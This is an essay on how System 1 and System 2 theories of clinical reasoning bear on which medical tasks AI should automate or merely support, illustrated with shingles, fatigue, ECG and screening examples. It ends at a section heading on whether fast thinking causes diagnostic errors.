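# System 1 and System 2 thinking as a guide to automating or augmenting clinical tasks

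## Fast and slow thinking in diagnosis, and what it means to automate a task

Dual-process theories in psychology divide thinking into two kinds, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. Teachers of medicine adopted them to describe how doctors reach a diagnosis. Now that AI systems can read scans and work through written cases, some clinicians and researchers also use the theories to decide which parts of medical work a machine should take over and which it should only support. Two invented but ordinary patients illustrate the two kinds of thinking in a consulting room.

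A man of seventy comes to his family doctor with a burning pain on the left side of his chest. When he lifts his shirt, the doctor sees a band of small blisters that runs round from his spine and stops at his breastbone. She knows he has shingles before he has finished talking. She is taking little risk, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) says that once the rash has appeared, the signs are usually distinctive enough to diagnose shingles accurately without a laboratory test.

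Her next patient is a woman of forty-five who has been tired for five months. She sleeps badly and has gained a little weight, and the examination finds nothing abnormal. Too many diseases could explain this. *Underlying disease risk among patients with fatigue* (White, Zakkak and colleagues, 2024) compared 304,914 patients who went to an English general practice with new fatigue with 423,671 who had consulted about something else. Of the 237 diseases studied, 151 were more common over the next year in the tired women than in the other women, and 127 were more common in the tired men than in the other men. No single disease accounts for much of this. Even depression, which showed the largest excess in men, was diagnosed in only 3.2% of the tired men within the year, against 0.8% of the others. *The differential diagnosis of tiredness* (Stadje, Dornieden and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 26 primary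 care studies and put anaemia at 2.8% of such patients and cancer at 0.6%.

Some diseases on White's list don't explain the fatigue. High blood pressure ranks third among the men, perhaps partly because doctors measure it when they can't explain a man's tiredness. But the list does show why a doctor has to keep several possible diagnoses in mind, ask what each would lead her to expect, and order the tests that would distinguish them. The order in which she considers them also depends on the patient. Among men of eighty, 7.0% of those with fatigue had a cancer diagnosis within a year, about twice the share of those without it, while in women cancer was well down the ranking at every age.

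### What defines the two kinds of thinking

The doctor recognised shingles through System 1 thinking, which is fast, automatic and takes little effort. In diagnosis, it consists mainly of recognising familiar patterns. Her work on the tired woman is System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate and uses working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is thinking about. Greengrass (2026), in *Transforming clinical reasoning*, gives the capacity of working memory as four or five items, each of which fades within ten to twenty seconds unless rehearsed. A doctor weighing depression, thyroid disease, anaemia, diabetes and poor sleep has already filled that capacity.

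*Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defines System 1 by its autonomy rather than its speed, which most people would pick out as the difference between the two systems. An autonomous process starts when its trigger appears and runs without help from working memory. The doctor cannot look at the blisters and decide not to see shingles. The defining feature of System 2 is that it needs working memory, because it involves cognitive decoupling, which means holding a supposition apart from one's beliefs about the world as it is. An example is the thought "Suppose her thyroid is underactive; then she ought to feel the cold, and a blood test ought to show it."

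The other features on the familiar lists (speed, lack of awareness, the ability to handle many things at once, proneness to error) only tend to go with one kind of thinking or the other. Deliberation can be quick and careless, so a fast or wrong answer doesn't prove that System 1 produced it. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy that intuition produces all the bias and reflection all the correct answers, because intuition does well where people have had long practice with useful cues, and reflection can itself go wrong. This matters in medicine, where writers often use "System 1" as a euphemism for jumping to conclusions. Where diagnostic errors come from is a separate, disputed question.

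Some psychologists doubt that there are two kinds of thinking, arguing that intuition and deliberation both follow rules, so a single process could explain the data. The best reply comes from experiments on belief bias, the tendency to be swayed by a believable conclusion when asked to judge only logic. Given the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, 71% of participants accepted the invalid conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Only 10% accepted an equally invalid argument whose conclusion was hard to believe. Other experimenters then hurried people, or made them hold something else in memory while they reasoned. Logical accuracy fell and the influence of belief grew, as one would expect if the added demands had disrupted one process and left another running. If they had only made the puzzles harder, people should have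 guessed more and been less influenced by belief. This is good evidence for the distinction in laboratory puzzles. Applying it to a clinic requires the further assumption that a doctor's grasp of a rash and a layman's hunch about cigarettes are the same sort of thing.

Evans and Stanovich no longer use the terms "System 1" and "System 2", which Stanovich introduced in 1999 as neutral labels. The word "system" suggests two particular places or mechanisms in the brain, whereas the automatic side consists of many different processes, some innate and some learned through practice. They now write of "Type 1" and "Type 2" processes, which implies only that the two differ in kind. Medical writers have mostly kept the older terms, and so does this discussion, with "recognition" and "deliberation" as everyday words for what the two do in clinical work.

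### Illness scripts

Medical education usually explains a doctor's ability to recognize a disease by the illness script, a clinician's stored picture of that disease. *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2015) describes the script as a network of linked knowledge about enabling conditions, the fault and its consequences. The enabling conditions are the circumstances that make the disease likely, the fault is what goes wrong in the body, and the consequences are the symptoms and signs. The table fills in these parts for shingles, using the CDC's account, and for herpes simplex infection of the skin, which can be mistaken for shingles, using mainly the case report *Recurrent Cutaneous Herpes Simplex Virus Infection in an Immunocompetent Young Adult* (2026).

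| Part of the script | Shingles | Recurrent herpes simplex of the skin |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling conditions | The patient carries the chickenpox virus; the risk rises sharply after fifty and with weakened immunity | Age and weak immunity matter less; healthy young adults get it |
| Fault | The virus has lain dormant in nerve roots near the spine since the chickenpox, and becomes active again as immunity to it declines | A different virus, herpes simplex type 1 or 2, infects the skin and flares up repeatedly |
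| Consequences | Pain, itching or tingling, then clusters of blisters in one or two neighbouring dermatomes (strips of skin that each belong to one spinal nerve), usually on one side only; heals in two to four weeks; most people have it once | Blisters that come back in the same place, sometimes along a dermatome |

Early cues call up a clinician's whole script at once, usually below awareness, and the script then supplies expectations. In an example from Lubarsky and colleagues, a young woman comes in clutching the left side of her head and says that the pain started slowly. The physician's migraine script leads him to expect a severe, throbbing headache and a dislike of light, so he asks about these. If the answers fit, he may assume the rest without asking, for instance that sleep brings relief. Scripts save effort in this way, but they can also lead a doctor to believe something about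 a patient that nobody has checked.

Now suppose she has a fever. Fever does not fit the migraine script, and it makes the physician think of another, for brain abscess. The physician then looks for findings that would fit one script and not the other, until one matches well enough to act on. Afterwards the details of the case stay in memory and adjust the script for next time.

The competing scripts were harder to separate in the herpes simplex case. Doctors had told a young woman that she had recurrent shingles, and her blisters looked right for it and were in a plausible place. But her enabling conditions (youth and a normal immune system) and her history (a rash that kept returning to the same spot) did not fit. A laboratory test on fluid from the blisters can settle such a doubt. A photograph of the rash alone would have given a person or program only part of one row of the table.

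Scripts also explain why a tired patient can call for deliberation. Raharjanti, Wiguna and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry*, a review of theories of clinical reasoning, explain that clinicians need to deliberate when no script fits the patient adequately, or when too many do. Tiredness alone fits too many, because it is among the consequences in many scripts and distinctive of hardly any.

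Scripts grow and shift in emphasis with practice. Novices lean on the fault, the biology they learned in lectures, while experienced clinicians rely more on who the patient is and how the illness shows itself. In *The role of illness scripts in the development of medical diagnostic expertise*, Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt (1998) asked people at different levels of training to describe diseases. More expert participants gave less biomedical detail, and those who had seen more patients with a disease named more of its enabling conditions. These are correlations in what people chose to mention, and the experts had probably not forgotten the biology they left out. Still, the results fit the idea that contact with patients teaches a clinician who gets a disease in a way that a textbook does not. This would also explain why scripts differ between doctors, since each has met different patients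 in different places. It is unclear how much of this knowledge clinicians could put into words, even if asked.

### Croskerry's model of diagnosis

In *A Universal Model of Diagnostic Reasoning* (2009), the Canadian emergency physician Pat Croskerry combined recognition and deliberation in a single account of diagnosis. The model first branches on whether the doctor recognises the patient's symptoms and signs.

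If she recognises them, System 1 responds at once and without effort. It also brings other automatic reactions that she may not notice, such as rules of thumb, hunches, and liking or disliking the patient. If she does not recognise them, or if the picture is ambiguous, System 2 takes over. Croskerry's example is a headache all over the head, which might be caused by muscle tension, migraine, meningitis or a bleed around the brain. The doctor has to tell these apart by searching systematically, one line of thought at a time.

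Four further features make this more than a sorting device.

With practice, doctors come to recognize conditions they once had to reason through. A medical student seeing a shingles rash for the first time has to work out the diagnosis, but after enough cases it becomes a reflex. Whether a case calls for recognition or deliberation therefore depends on the particular doctor and patient, and it changes over a career. Diseases and tasks cannot be sorted permanently into System 1 and System 2 work, which makes it hard to use those labels to divide clinical tasks between people and machines.

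Deliberation can also overrule recognition. A doctor may at first glance take a rash for shingles, then reconsider on noticing that it crosses the midline of the body or does not follow a dermatome. Croskerry calls this the rational override. It depends on the doctor being rested and undistracted. According to a figure he cites, diagnostic errors can rise fivefold with fatigue and lack of sleep.

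The opposite also happens, as when a physician learns a well-tested decision rule for estimating the chance of a clot in the lung, agrees that it is the best approach, and then goes with his feeling when he sees a real patient. Croskerry calls this the "dysrationalia override". He allows that it is occasionally wise, because a rule based on averages can miss something about a particular patient. But he thinks it is irrational as a general habit, and he partly blames it for doctors' slowness to adopt decision rules that outperform them.

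The last step, called calibration, is the least developed part of the model. The results of both kinds of thinking, whether or not they have influenced each other, feed into a final judgement, which produces the diagnosis.

Croskerry acknowledges that not all medical reasoning falls neatly into one system or the other, and he mentions a rival view in which thinking moves back and forth along a continuum between intuition and analysis. But his table of characteristics fits poorly with Evans and Stanovich's account. It gives System 1 low reliability and fairly common errors, and System 2 high reliability and rare errors, as if these traits were inherent. Raharjanti and colleagues give a counterexample. A psychiatrist who fails to draw out a psychotic patient's depressive symptoms may reason impeccably from incomplete information and diagnose schizophrenia when the right answer is schizoaffective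 disorder, which combines psychosis with disturbed mood.

Researchers also disagree about when deliberation happens. In Croskerry's model, a doctor who recognises shingles may never deliberate at all. Raharjanti and colleagues contrast this with Pelaccia's view that analytic thinking always comes in to confirm or refute what intuition has proposed. If Pelaccia is right, handing recognition to a machine can remove that check, and whoever installs the machine has to ask who now does the checking, whereas on Croskerry's model there was often no check to lose. The theory that Evans and Stanovich favour falls in between, with intuition supplying a default answer and reflection that may or may not step in. In the case of the tired woman, the doctor may have thought of depression in the first minute and organised all the careful work that followed around it.

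### Automating a task, stage by stage

Automation here means that a machine carries out a task and its result stands without a clinician deciding the case. In augmentation, the clinician decides, and the machine supplies information, suggestions or criticism. The distinction is not always clear, because it depends on how the task is defined.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided tasks into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. They also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so a person who keeps three of the four functions will not do them quite as before.

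Medication reconciliation, the routine hospital task of checking the drugs a patient actually takes against those the hospital has ordered, shows how the breakdown works. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (2026), a review of the research, matches the task's steps to the four functions. Acquisition is assembling the best possible list of the patient's medicines, analysis is finding the discrepancies, and selection is deciding what to do about each. Action may be updating the record, telling the ward or explaining the change to the patient. A hospital might let software do acquisition and analysis unsupervised and leave selection to a pharmacist.

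Diagnosing and treating shingles can be divided into steps in the same way. Someone asks about the pain and has the patient lift his shirt. A person or a program names the rash. Someone then decides on treatment, usually one of three antiviral drugs, and whether the rash is near an eye and threatens his sight. Then someone writes the prescription. An experienced doctor does most of this at once, and it feels like a single act of recognition. A program that classifies photographs of skin takes over only the naming, and it can do that only because a person, perhaps the patient, has already decided that this patch of skin was worth photographing.

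*Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) distinguishes three levels of machine involvement and recommends choosing among them separately for each activity.

- Autonomy: the machine does the work without direct human input. Its output either feeds into a larger process as one more piece of information or counts as a decision that people merely monitor.
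- Assistance: the machine produces a clue, a diagnosis or a recommendation, and a person reviews it and accepts or rejects it.
- Augmentation: the person does the thinking and the machine helps with it, for example by laying out several possible choices with the good and bad consequences of each.

From here on, "augmentation" covers the last two, because the clinician decides in both. Sokol and colleagues would still want them kept distinct. They object that most decision-support software hands over a finished conclusion, which competes with the doctor's own judgement and is then called support. For the tired patient, a program that displays "probable depression: accept or reject?" and one that lists six candidates with the findings for and against each are both augmentation in this broad sense, but they leave the doctor with quite different work.

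The level of autonomy can differ between stages of the same diagnosis. Laboratory machines already analyse the tired woman's blood, and her doctor accepts the results. Sokol and colleagues point out that the doctor can do this without understanding the chemistry because manufacturers, regulators and laboratory staff are accountable for the results. The blood count is therefore automated, but the doctor still makes the diagnosis that rests on it. People can argue for a long time over whether to "automate diagnosis" because they have different stages in mind.

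The word "augment" is also used in conflicting ways. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (2022) lists three classes of AI service in the American billing codes for medical procedures: assistive, augmentative and autonomous. They are ordered by how much work the machine does for the physician, so an "augmentative" service does more of it than an "assistive" one. For Sokol and colleagues, augmentation leaves the human with more of the thinking than assistance does. A buyer therefore learns little from a claim that a product "augments" doctors until the seller explains which sense is meant.

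Hospitals can divide the work by case as well as by stage. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* (2024), a legal analysis of European data-protection law, describes partly automated systems that make the medical decision themselves but ask for human input in certain instances. Such a system needs an allocation rule, a rule for assigning tasks or cases to the machine, the clinician, or both. In Croskerry's model, the doctor sorts familiar cases from unfamiliar ones in her head when she sees the patient. In a partly automated clinic, the software has to do this, and a case can look familiar when it isn't. For example, the young woman with herpes simplex had a diagnosis of recurrent shingles until someone considered her age.

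## The case for automating recognition and leaving deliberation to clinicians

The simplest allocation rule that dual-process theory suggests gives recognition to machines and leaves deliberation to clinicians. Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, state such a rule in a few sentences of a long theoretical paper on how to specify what a medical AI system can competently do. Put as instructions, it comes to this:

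- Automate a task if a clinician does it by recognising a pattern that fits an established illness script, provided that developers can collect the data to train a machine on it.
- Augment the clinician if the task calls for deliberation, either because the case is new or because the choice involves a trade-off between values or turns on what the patient prefers.
- Hesitate to automate anything that depends on tacit intuition, the knowledge that clinicians use but cannot fully put into words. Such tasks may stay unsuitable for machines however well the machines score.

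Other considerations can change whether a task should be automated or left to clinicians. Tasks that rely on knowledge people can write down, such as guidelines and diagnostic criteria, are better suited to automation. Irreversible or high-stakes decisions call for more human oversight. Clinicians should keep tasks in which the treatment works partly through a human relationship, even if a machine could do them.

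Safavi-Naini's group assigns authority to single steps rather than whole systems. In one of its examples, a patient with intermittent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, wears a patch that records the heartbeat continuously. Software collects the signal and turns any abnormal stretch into a structured description without human involvement. The group treats sorting the abnormality by urgency as augmentation, because the result feeds directly into the clinician's reasoning. A clinician has to confirm before the system sends an ambulance. A cardiologist could often judge the urgency at a glance, so a rule based only on the kind of thinking would automate that step too. Although the group gives the fullest statement of the rule, it therefore also takes the stakes into account. It has not yet tried the framework on a working clinical system, and it acknowledges the need for such a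 test.

### The argument, premise by premise

The paper asserts the rule more than it argues for it, but a good argument is available.

The case for automating recognition starts with the repetition of familiar cases. A screening programme for diabetic eye disease photographs the retinas of thousands of people, and a grader answers the same question about every picture. Each picture takes an expert very little time, but the total time is large, and the programme accumulates examples.

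Machines can learn from such examples through supervised learning, which Ng (2016) explained to business readers in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*. Developers show a program many inputs paired with the right response, until it can produce the response for a new input. The method needed a lot of data. Ng estimated at the time that a program that tagged photographs required tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures.

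This method is attractive in medicine because the expert need not explain how she recognizes what she sees. In *Fifty years of computer analysis in chest imaging*, van Ginneken (2017) gives the example of lung fissures, the thin boundaries between the lobes. One group of researchers reasoned that a fissure should appear on a scan as a thin bright sheet, and wrote a formula to detect such sheets. Another group trained a program on points labeled as on or off a fissure. The trained program did better, especially on noisy low-dose scans, where the reasoning behind the formula no longer held. Its designers still chose the image features it used. In deep learning, which came to dominate image analysis after 2012, the program learns the features as well.

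A doctor who recognises shingles probably could not say exactly what she sees, but she can label a thousand photographs for a program to learn from. Her knowledge is partly tacit, so the warning about tacit intuition does not fit this case well. The warning makes better sense for intuitions whose inputs nobody records. A nurse may feel that a patient "looks ill" from his colour, his breathing and the way he answers, but a program that reads only his chart cannot learn from those signs.

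People can also check the answers to recognition tasks. *Toward an epistemic grounding of clinical reasoning* (Pierotti and Cremaschi, 2026) observes that medical AI has succeeded mostly with well-defined conditions and standardised sources of information, which allow people to test a program against a shared reference standard. For example, a laboratory can check a program's diagnosis of shingles. Developers need such answers as labels, and hospitals need them afterwards to find out how often the program errs. Without them, it would be reckless to accept the program's result as final. The paper contrasts this with psychological diagnosis, where the same words and behaviour can support several explanations of a person's distress, and no test picks out the right one.

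All this shows that a machine could take over recognition, but not yet that it should do so alone rather than advise a doctor. Safavi-Naini and colleagues remark, though not to argue for automation, that a doctor's own intuition works below awareness, whereas she has to consider a machine's suggestion consciously. The suggestion therefore adds to her mental load, however fast the machine is. A doctor who knows shingles on sight gains little from a program that suggests it, and she saves time only if she no longer has to look. Advice can still be worth the extra effort where experts miss things, as they do on mammograms, so this argument is more about time and attention than accuracy.

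There are two reasons to leave deliberation to clinicians. First, new or rare presentations provide few examples for training a program. A hospital that has seen a disease twice has only two labeled cases. Second, some choices depend on values, so there is no right answer to use as a label. Two men with the same cancer and the same scans can reasonably choose different treatments, and a program trained on past choices would learn what similar men usually chose, not what either man should choose.

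Safavi-Naini and colleagues argue that both novel and value-laden decisions should stay with clinicians because they involve moral judgement and accountability, which must remain with people. This reason is strong for value-laden decisions but weak for novel ones. When a woman's fatigue has a rare cause, there is a correct diagnosis, and a test may eventually confirm it. AI lacks only enough examples to learn from, and better methods may need fewer. Pierotti and Cremaschi doubt that AI can do a psychologist's work of interpretation, but they accept a recent AI disproof of a geometry conjecture as compelling evidence that language models can generate new ideas. So the case for keeping unfamiliar diagnoses with clinicians could weaken or disappear as AI improves, while the case for keeping value-laden choices with them does not depend on AI's abilities.

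### Where the idea came from

The idea of giving perceptual work to computers predates the terms System 1 and System 2. In 1960 the American physician Lee Lusted described early studies of a computer that would "read" chest X-rays. *Diagnostic Video Data Processing* (Lusted, 1960) proposed that the computer separate obviously abnormal films from normal ones, one of the purest recognition tasks in radiology. Six years later the Iowa doctor Gwilym Lodwick introduced the term "computer-aided diagnosis" and wrote that there was "scarcely any repetitive function" in radiology that the computer could not help with.

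Lodwick's own system divided the work the other way round, leaving recognition to the doctor and analysis to the computer. Computers of the day could not take X-rays as input, so Lodwick looked at the films himself and scored features such as the tumour's size, the sharpness of its edge and any cavities. According to van Ginneken, the computer then combined the scores to predict whether a patient with lung cancer would still be alive a year later. Over the next fifty years, computers gradually took over more of the doctor's part. Programs began to process the images, then learned how to weigh features that people had chosen, and finally learned to find the features themselves.

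The best-known version of this rule of thumb came from outside medicine. In November 2016, Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, told executives that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online. He added that such tasks are usually part of a larger process, and that working out how they connect to it also matters.

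People who apply this rule to medicine change it in two ways, often without noticing. First, they replace Ng's typical person, who cannot read a mammogram in a second, with a trained expert whose quick judgment rests on years of cases, which extends the rule to many more tasks. Second, they infer that machines cannot do tasks that take longer than a second, and this is the claim that would reserve deliberation for clinicians. Ng did not make that claim, and it does not follow from his rule. His rule also tests for speed, which Evans and Stanovich treat as only a typical correlate of System 1.

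Saurabh Jha, a radiologist, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist, soon offered a version for radiologists, arguing in the medical journal *JAMA* that they should let computers displace them from some work to avoid being replaced. *Radiologists and Pathologists as 'Information Specialists'* reports that the two advised their colleagues to look for "cognitively simple tasks" to give to AI, such as screening for lung cancer on CT scans. Others made forecasts about the whole profession. Applied Radiology's *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence* recalls Ng's remark to *The Economist* that a specialised radiologist might be in more danger from machines than Ng's executive assistant, and an October 2016 message from the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton urging an end to the training of radiologists.

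Forecasts about tasks have been more accurate than the forecast about the job. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial in which radiologists still read the mammograms, but AI support raised cancer detection and cut their reading workload by 44%. It also reviews a trial in which a program screened for diabetic eye disease without a specialist rechecking the images. Few people in 2016 expected the results on slower, deliberate tasks. In a randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning on written cases, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and physicians without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

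Writers today mostly accept only parts of the rule. In *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025) find it most promising for AI to handle information processing and pattern recognition while people concentrate on complex reasoning, ethical judgement and interpersonal care, which they call uniquely human strengths. But they would eventually allow a machine to act alone only in narrow, low-risk tasks, and much of the pattern recognition in intensive care is high-risk. Their review also reports that a language model tuned for diagnostic reasoning included the correct diagnosis among its first ten suggestions in 59.1% of cases, against 33.6% for clinicians working without help. This result fits the division of labour badly, because listing what might be wrong with a puzzling patient is close to the centre of what doctors mean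 by complex reasoning.

Payne, Chen and Longhurst (2026), in *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era*, hold a looser version of this view. Charles Friedman's 2009 "theorem" is an unproved maxim that a person working with an information resource does better than the same person without it. Payne and colleagues extend it to whole health systems, and predict that a system which continuously optimises the way people and AI work together will outperform either alone. Machines share responsibility for repetitive, data-heavy and pattern-based tasks, while people keep ethical reasoning, judgement in context and relationships with patients. This division does not require clinicians to let the machine's result stand, and Payne and colleagues expect oversight to tighten or relax with the risk, the complexity of the task and the results. Their prediction is hard to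 test, because a defender could always attribute a contrary result, such as physicians with GPT-4 doing worse than GPT-4 alone in the trial, to a collaboration that had not yet been optimised.

### Seven tasks

The table applies the rule to seven ordinary medical tasks. The last column gives the answer for the step that is easiest to decide by the rule, and for the rest of the task if the answer there is different.

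| Task | Recognition in it | Deliberation in it | Answer under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the retina, to screen for diabetic eye disease | Seeing small bleeds and other damage | Very little until someone needs treatment | Automate |
| Electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) | Naming the rhythm and spotting abnormal shapes | Deciding whether the tracing explains this patient's symptoms | Automate the description, augment the diagnosis |
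| Typical shingles rash | Naming the rash | Choosing treatment; judging the danger to an eye | Automate the naming, augment the rest |
| Repeat prescription | Seeing that nothing has changed | Asking whether the patient still needs the drug | Unclear |
| Unexplained fatigue | Catching an occasional telltale sign | Nearly all of it | Augment |
| Surgery or radiotherapy for prostate cancer | Grading the biopsy and reading the scans | Weighing one set of side effects against another | Augment the choice, perhaps automate the grading |
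| Goals of care near death | Seeing that the patient is dying | Working out what the patient wants from the time left | Augment |

Reading retinal photographs fits the rule best. The picture is standardised, the question is narrow, graders have labelled large numbers of images, and a doubtful result leads only to an eye examination. The rule's opposite extreme is working out what a dying patient hopes for, which no one can label in the same way. A patient may want every treatment until a grandchild is born and then none. A program could usefully identify patients who are likely to die within months, to prompt a doctor to raise the subject. But the conversation itself is part of what helps the patient, so Safavi-Naini and colleagues would leave it to people.

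For prostate cancer that has not spread, surgery and radiotherapy often offer similar chances of survival, but surgery more often causes urine leakage and radiotherapy more often causes bowel problems. The patient chooses with a doctor's help, so under the rule, the decision clearly stays with them. But the reasonable options depend on a grade that a pathologist assigns by looking at the biopsy, which is skilled recognition. If a machine does the grading, its errors carry over into a discussion that everyone in the room regards as human. Safavi-Naini and colleagues warn of this problem in systems that chain several programs together, where a clinician who believes she is weighing advice may not know that another program has already decided something on its own.

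Reading an electrocardiogram mixes the two kinds of thinking more closely. Emergency physicians recognise the tracing of a major heart attack and act on it at once, and tracings with known outcomes are plentiful, so the rule alone would lead us to automate this task. But the high stakes are a reason for oversight, and the same part of the tracing can be similarly elevated when the sac around the heart is inflamed, or in a healthy young man. Telling these apart takes the patient's age, history and often a second tracing. Diagnosing fatigue, by contrast, can shift mostly from deliberation to recognition. If the tired woman had a puffy face, dry skin and slow speech, her doctor might think of an underactive thyroid before starting on any list.

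A rule that considers only the kind of thinking a task requires would wrongly leave repeat prescriptions to clinicians. In *Partners in Practice*, a 2025 study based on focus groups, primary care physicians wished for an AI system that would manage all prescription renewals and recommend the necessary blood tests. This work consists largely of checking the dose, the interactions and the date of the last kidney test against written rules. A person who does it properly uses working memory step by step, so it is System 2 work by Evans and Stanovich's definition. It is also among the easiest work in medicine to automate, because ordinary software can follow written rules without learning anything. Safavi-Naini and colleagues list the existence of written rules as a separate consideration from the kind of thinking involved.

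### What the rule takes for granted

To use the rule, someone has to tell recognition from deliberation before the work starts. Safavi-Naini and colleagues themselves describe the two as alternating within a single diagnosis, with intuition proposing explanations and analysis bringing new patterns to mind. The boundary also moves with a doctor's experience, as in Croskerry's model, though a hospital could settle that question by convention, for instance by counting as recognition whatever an experienced specialist would recognise. It would still need software to sort individual patients. In the design Safavi-Naini and colleagues describe, the machine stops and requests human confirmation when its confidence falls below a threshold. This should catch patients who look unusual, but it would do less for an unusual patient who looks typical, like the young woman with herpes simplex, because the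 program could be confident and wrong.

A second assumption is that machines are good at tasks people do by recognition and bad at those that need deliberation. Dual-process theory describes human minds, so it gives no reason to expect this. Human deliberation is slow and narrow partly because working memory holds so little. Greengrass argues that machines escape this limit and could consider far more possible diagnoses at once. On this view, deliberation is where doctors most need help. The same review reports that o1, an OpenAI model that reasons step by step, exceeded human baselines in listing possible diagnoses and in reasoning about diagnosis and treatment, though it also cites studies in which language models did poorly on uncurated clinical data. Safavi-Naini and colleagues include both kinds of processing in their model of an artificial agent, with rapid classification corresponding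 to System 1 and multi-step computation to System 2. They also maintain that success with one disease, task and setting is very little evidence of success with another. If they are right, a hospital cannot assume that a particular machine will do a task well there just because the task is one of recognition.

Finally, clinicians have to remain good at whatever the machines leave them. Doctors recognize unusual cases by comparing them with ordinary ones, which they learn by seeing them. A trainee whose clinic sends every typical rash to a program may see mainly unusual ones and have little to compare them with. Experienced doctors may lose skill too. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics began using it routinely and in 22.4% afterwards, though other changes over that period could also explain the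 drop.

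## The case for using machines as a slow check on clinical intuition

Other writers draw the opposite conclusion from the same psychology, and would leave recognition to the clinician and give the machine the deliberation she has no time for. An emergency doctor who sees a man with chest pain forms an impression almost at once. While she examines him, a program could search his old records, list other diseases that would explain his symptoms, and point out any finding that fits her impression poorly. She could hardly do this herself. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine*, Taylor, Sangal and colleagues (2024) report that emergency physicians spend only about a minute per patient on the records. They see such a program as System 2 support in a setting that runs mostly on System 1.

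Advocates of this check believe that intuition goes wrong in predictable ways. In anchoring, a doctor holds on to a first impression after later findings should have changed it. In premature closure, she stops looking for other explanations once one seems to fit. In availability bias, she thinks a disease is likely because an example comes easily to mind, perhaps last week's patient. A doctor who accepted the label "recurrent shingles" for the young woman with herpes simplex, and asked nothing more, would have made the first two errors. Castro (2025), in *Think twice, heal once*, a physician's opinion piece, argues that the speed that saves lives in an emergency also produces systematic errors, especially when doctors rely too much on intuition.

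### Inside and outside brains

The most developed version comes from a Japanese specialist in diagnosis. Shimizu (2022), in *System 2 Diagnostic Process for the Next Generation of Physicians*, divides System 2 into an "inside" brain, the doctor's own analysis, and an "outside" brain, made up of decision-support software and search engines such as PubMed and Google. The inside brain can work in four ways:

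- By symptom. The doctor sorts the causes of fainting, for example, into diseases that cut the blood supply to the whole brain, those that affect the part that keeps a person awake, and conditions that only resemble fainting, such as low blood sugar.
- By anatomy. She pictures a cross-section of the body at the painful spot and asks which structure in it could hurt.
- By mechanism. If numbness comes on when a limb moves, she considers whether the moving spine is pressing on a nerve.
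- By cause. She goes through categories such as vascular, cancerous and infectious. For a man of seventy-six who is rapidly losing consciousness, these suggest a bleed beneath the skull, a spreading tumour and herpes encephalitis.

The last approach works for any patient but takes the longest. While the doctor reasons, the software monitors her conclusions or suggests diagnoses when she is stuck. Shimizu calls this "mutual supervision" because the doctor also checks the software. In the "pivot and cluster" strategy, the doctor starts with the first diagnosis that comes to mind, the pivot, and then considers a cluster of diseases that look like it. If she thinks of shingles, the cluster would include herpes simplex. Developers have built a machine-learning system that uses the same strategy.

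Shimizu acknowledges that deliberation takes time and effort and can be less accurate than intuition for common, typical cases, and that systematic reviews have not yet found enough evidence that decision-support software improves care. Calling the software "System 2" is also problematic, because Evans and Stanovich tie System 2 to working memory. A search engine has no working memory, and a neural network that maps findings straight to a diagnosis looks more like recognition. The label fits only the software's role as a check.

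The best-known popular argument has a similar problem. *It's not just hype. AI could revolutionize diagnosis in medicine* (Singal and Jena, 2024), a newspaper article by two Harvard physicians, blames misdiagnosis partly on fatigue, haste, gaps in knowledge and mental shortcuts. They think AI is less susceptible to these, but they never mention System 1 or System 2. ICT&health's *AI reduces medical errors by minimizing 'System 1' in decisionmaking* (2024) added those terms when it reported on the article, with headings claiming that gut feelings have no place in medicine and that AI would "switch off System 1". It also drew on an essay by Eric Topol. *Medical Diagnostic Errors*, a Guts and Growth blog post, quotes Topol's forecast that AI will give second opinions through "automated, System 2 machine-thinking".

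Singal and Jena's examples are mostly of recognition. They praise "superhuman pattern matching" that finds strokes on brain scans within seconds, and describe programs that detect hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, from electrocardiogram patterns that no doctor had described. Experts think that only about 20% of people with this disease have a diagnosis. A cardiologist could study those tracings for hours without seeing the pattern, so the remedy there is better perception rather than slower thinking. Their estimate that doctors misread a familiar pattern in 15% to 20% of encounters also calls for caution, because Sánchez cites an estimate of 5.08% for diagnostic errors among American outpatients.

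Krieger (2026), in *Clinical cognition in the age of cardiovascular AI*, argues that software can support both intuition and deliberation. A program that highlights a subtle sign of a blocked artery on an electrocardiogram supports the cardiologist's intuitive recognition. A display that assembles six months of a heart-failure patient's weight, kidney function, drug doses and admissions supports deliberation, because nobody could hold all of that in mind. Both kinds of support can also mislead. A high-risk flag may draw a doctor's attention before she has begun to analyse the case, and a low-risk label may end her search too early, causing the premature closure the software was meant to prevent. Krieger therefore wants designers to slow the user down where the output is uncertain or conflicts with what she sees in the patient.

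### Does fast thinking cause the errors?

The case for a slow check is strongest if errors come from haste. Experimenters have tested whether they do by timing doctors, hurrying them, interrupting them and telling them to be careful.

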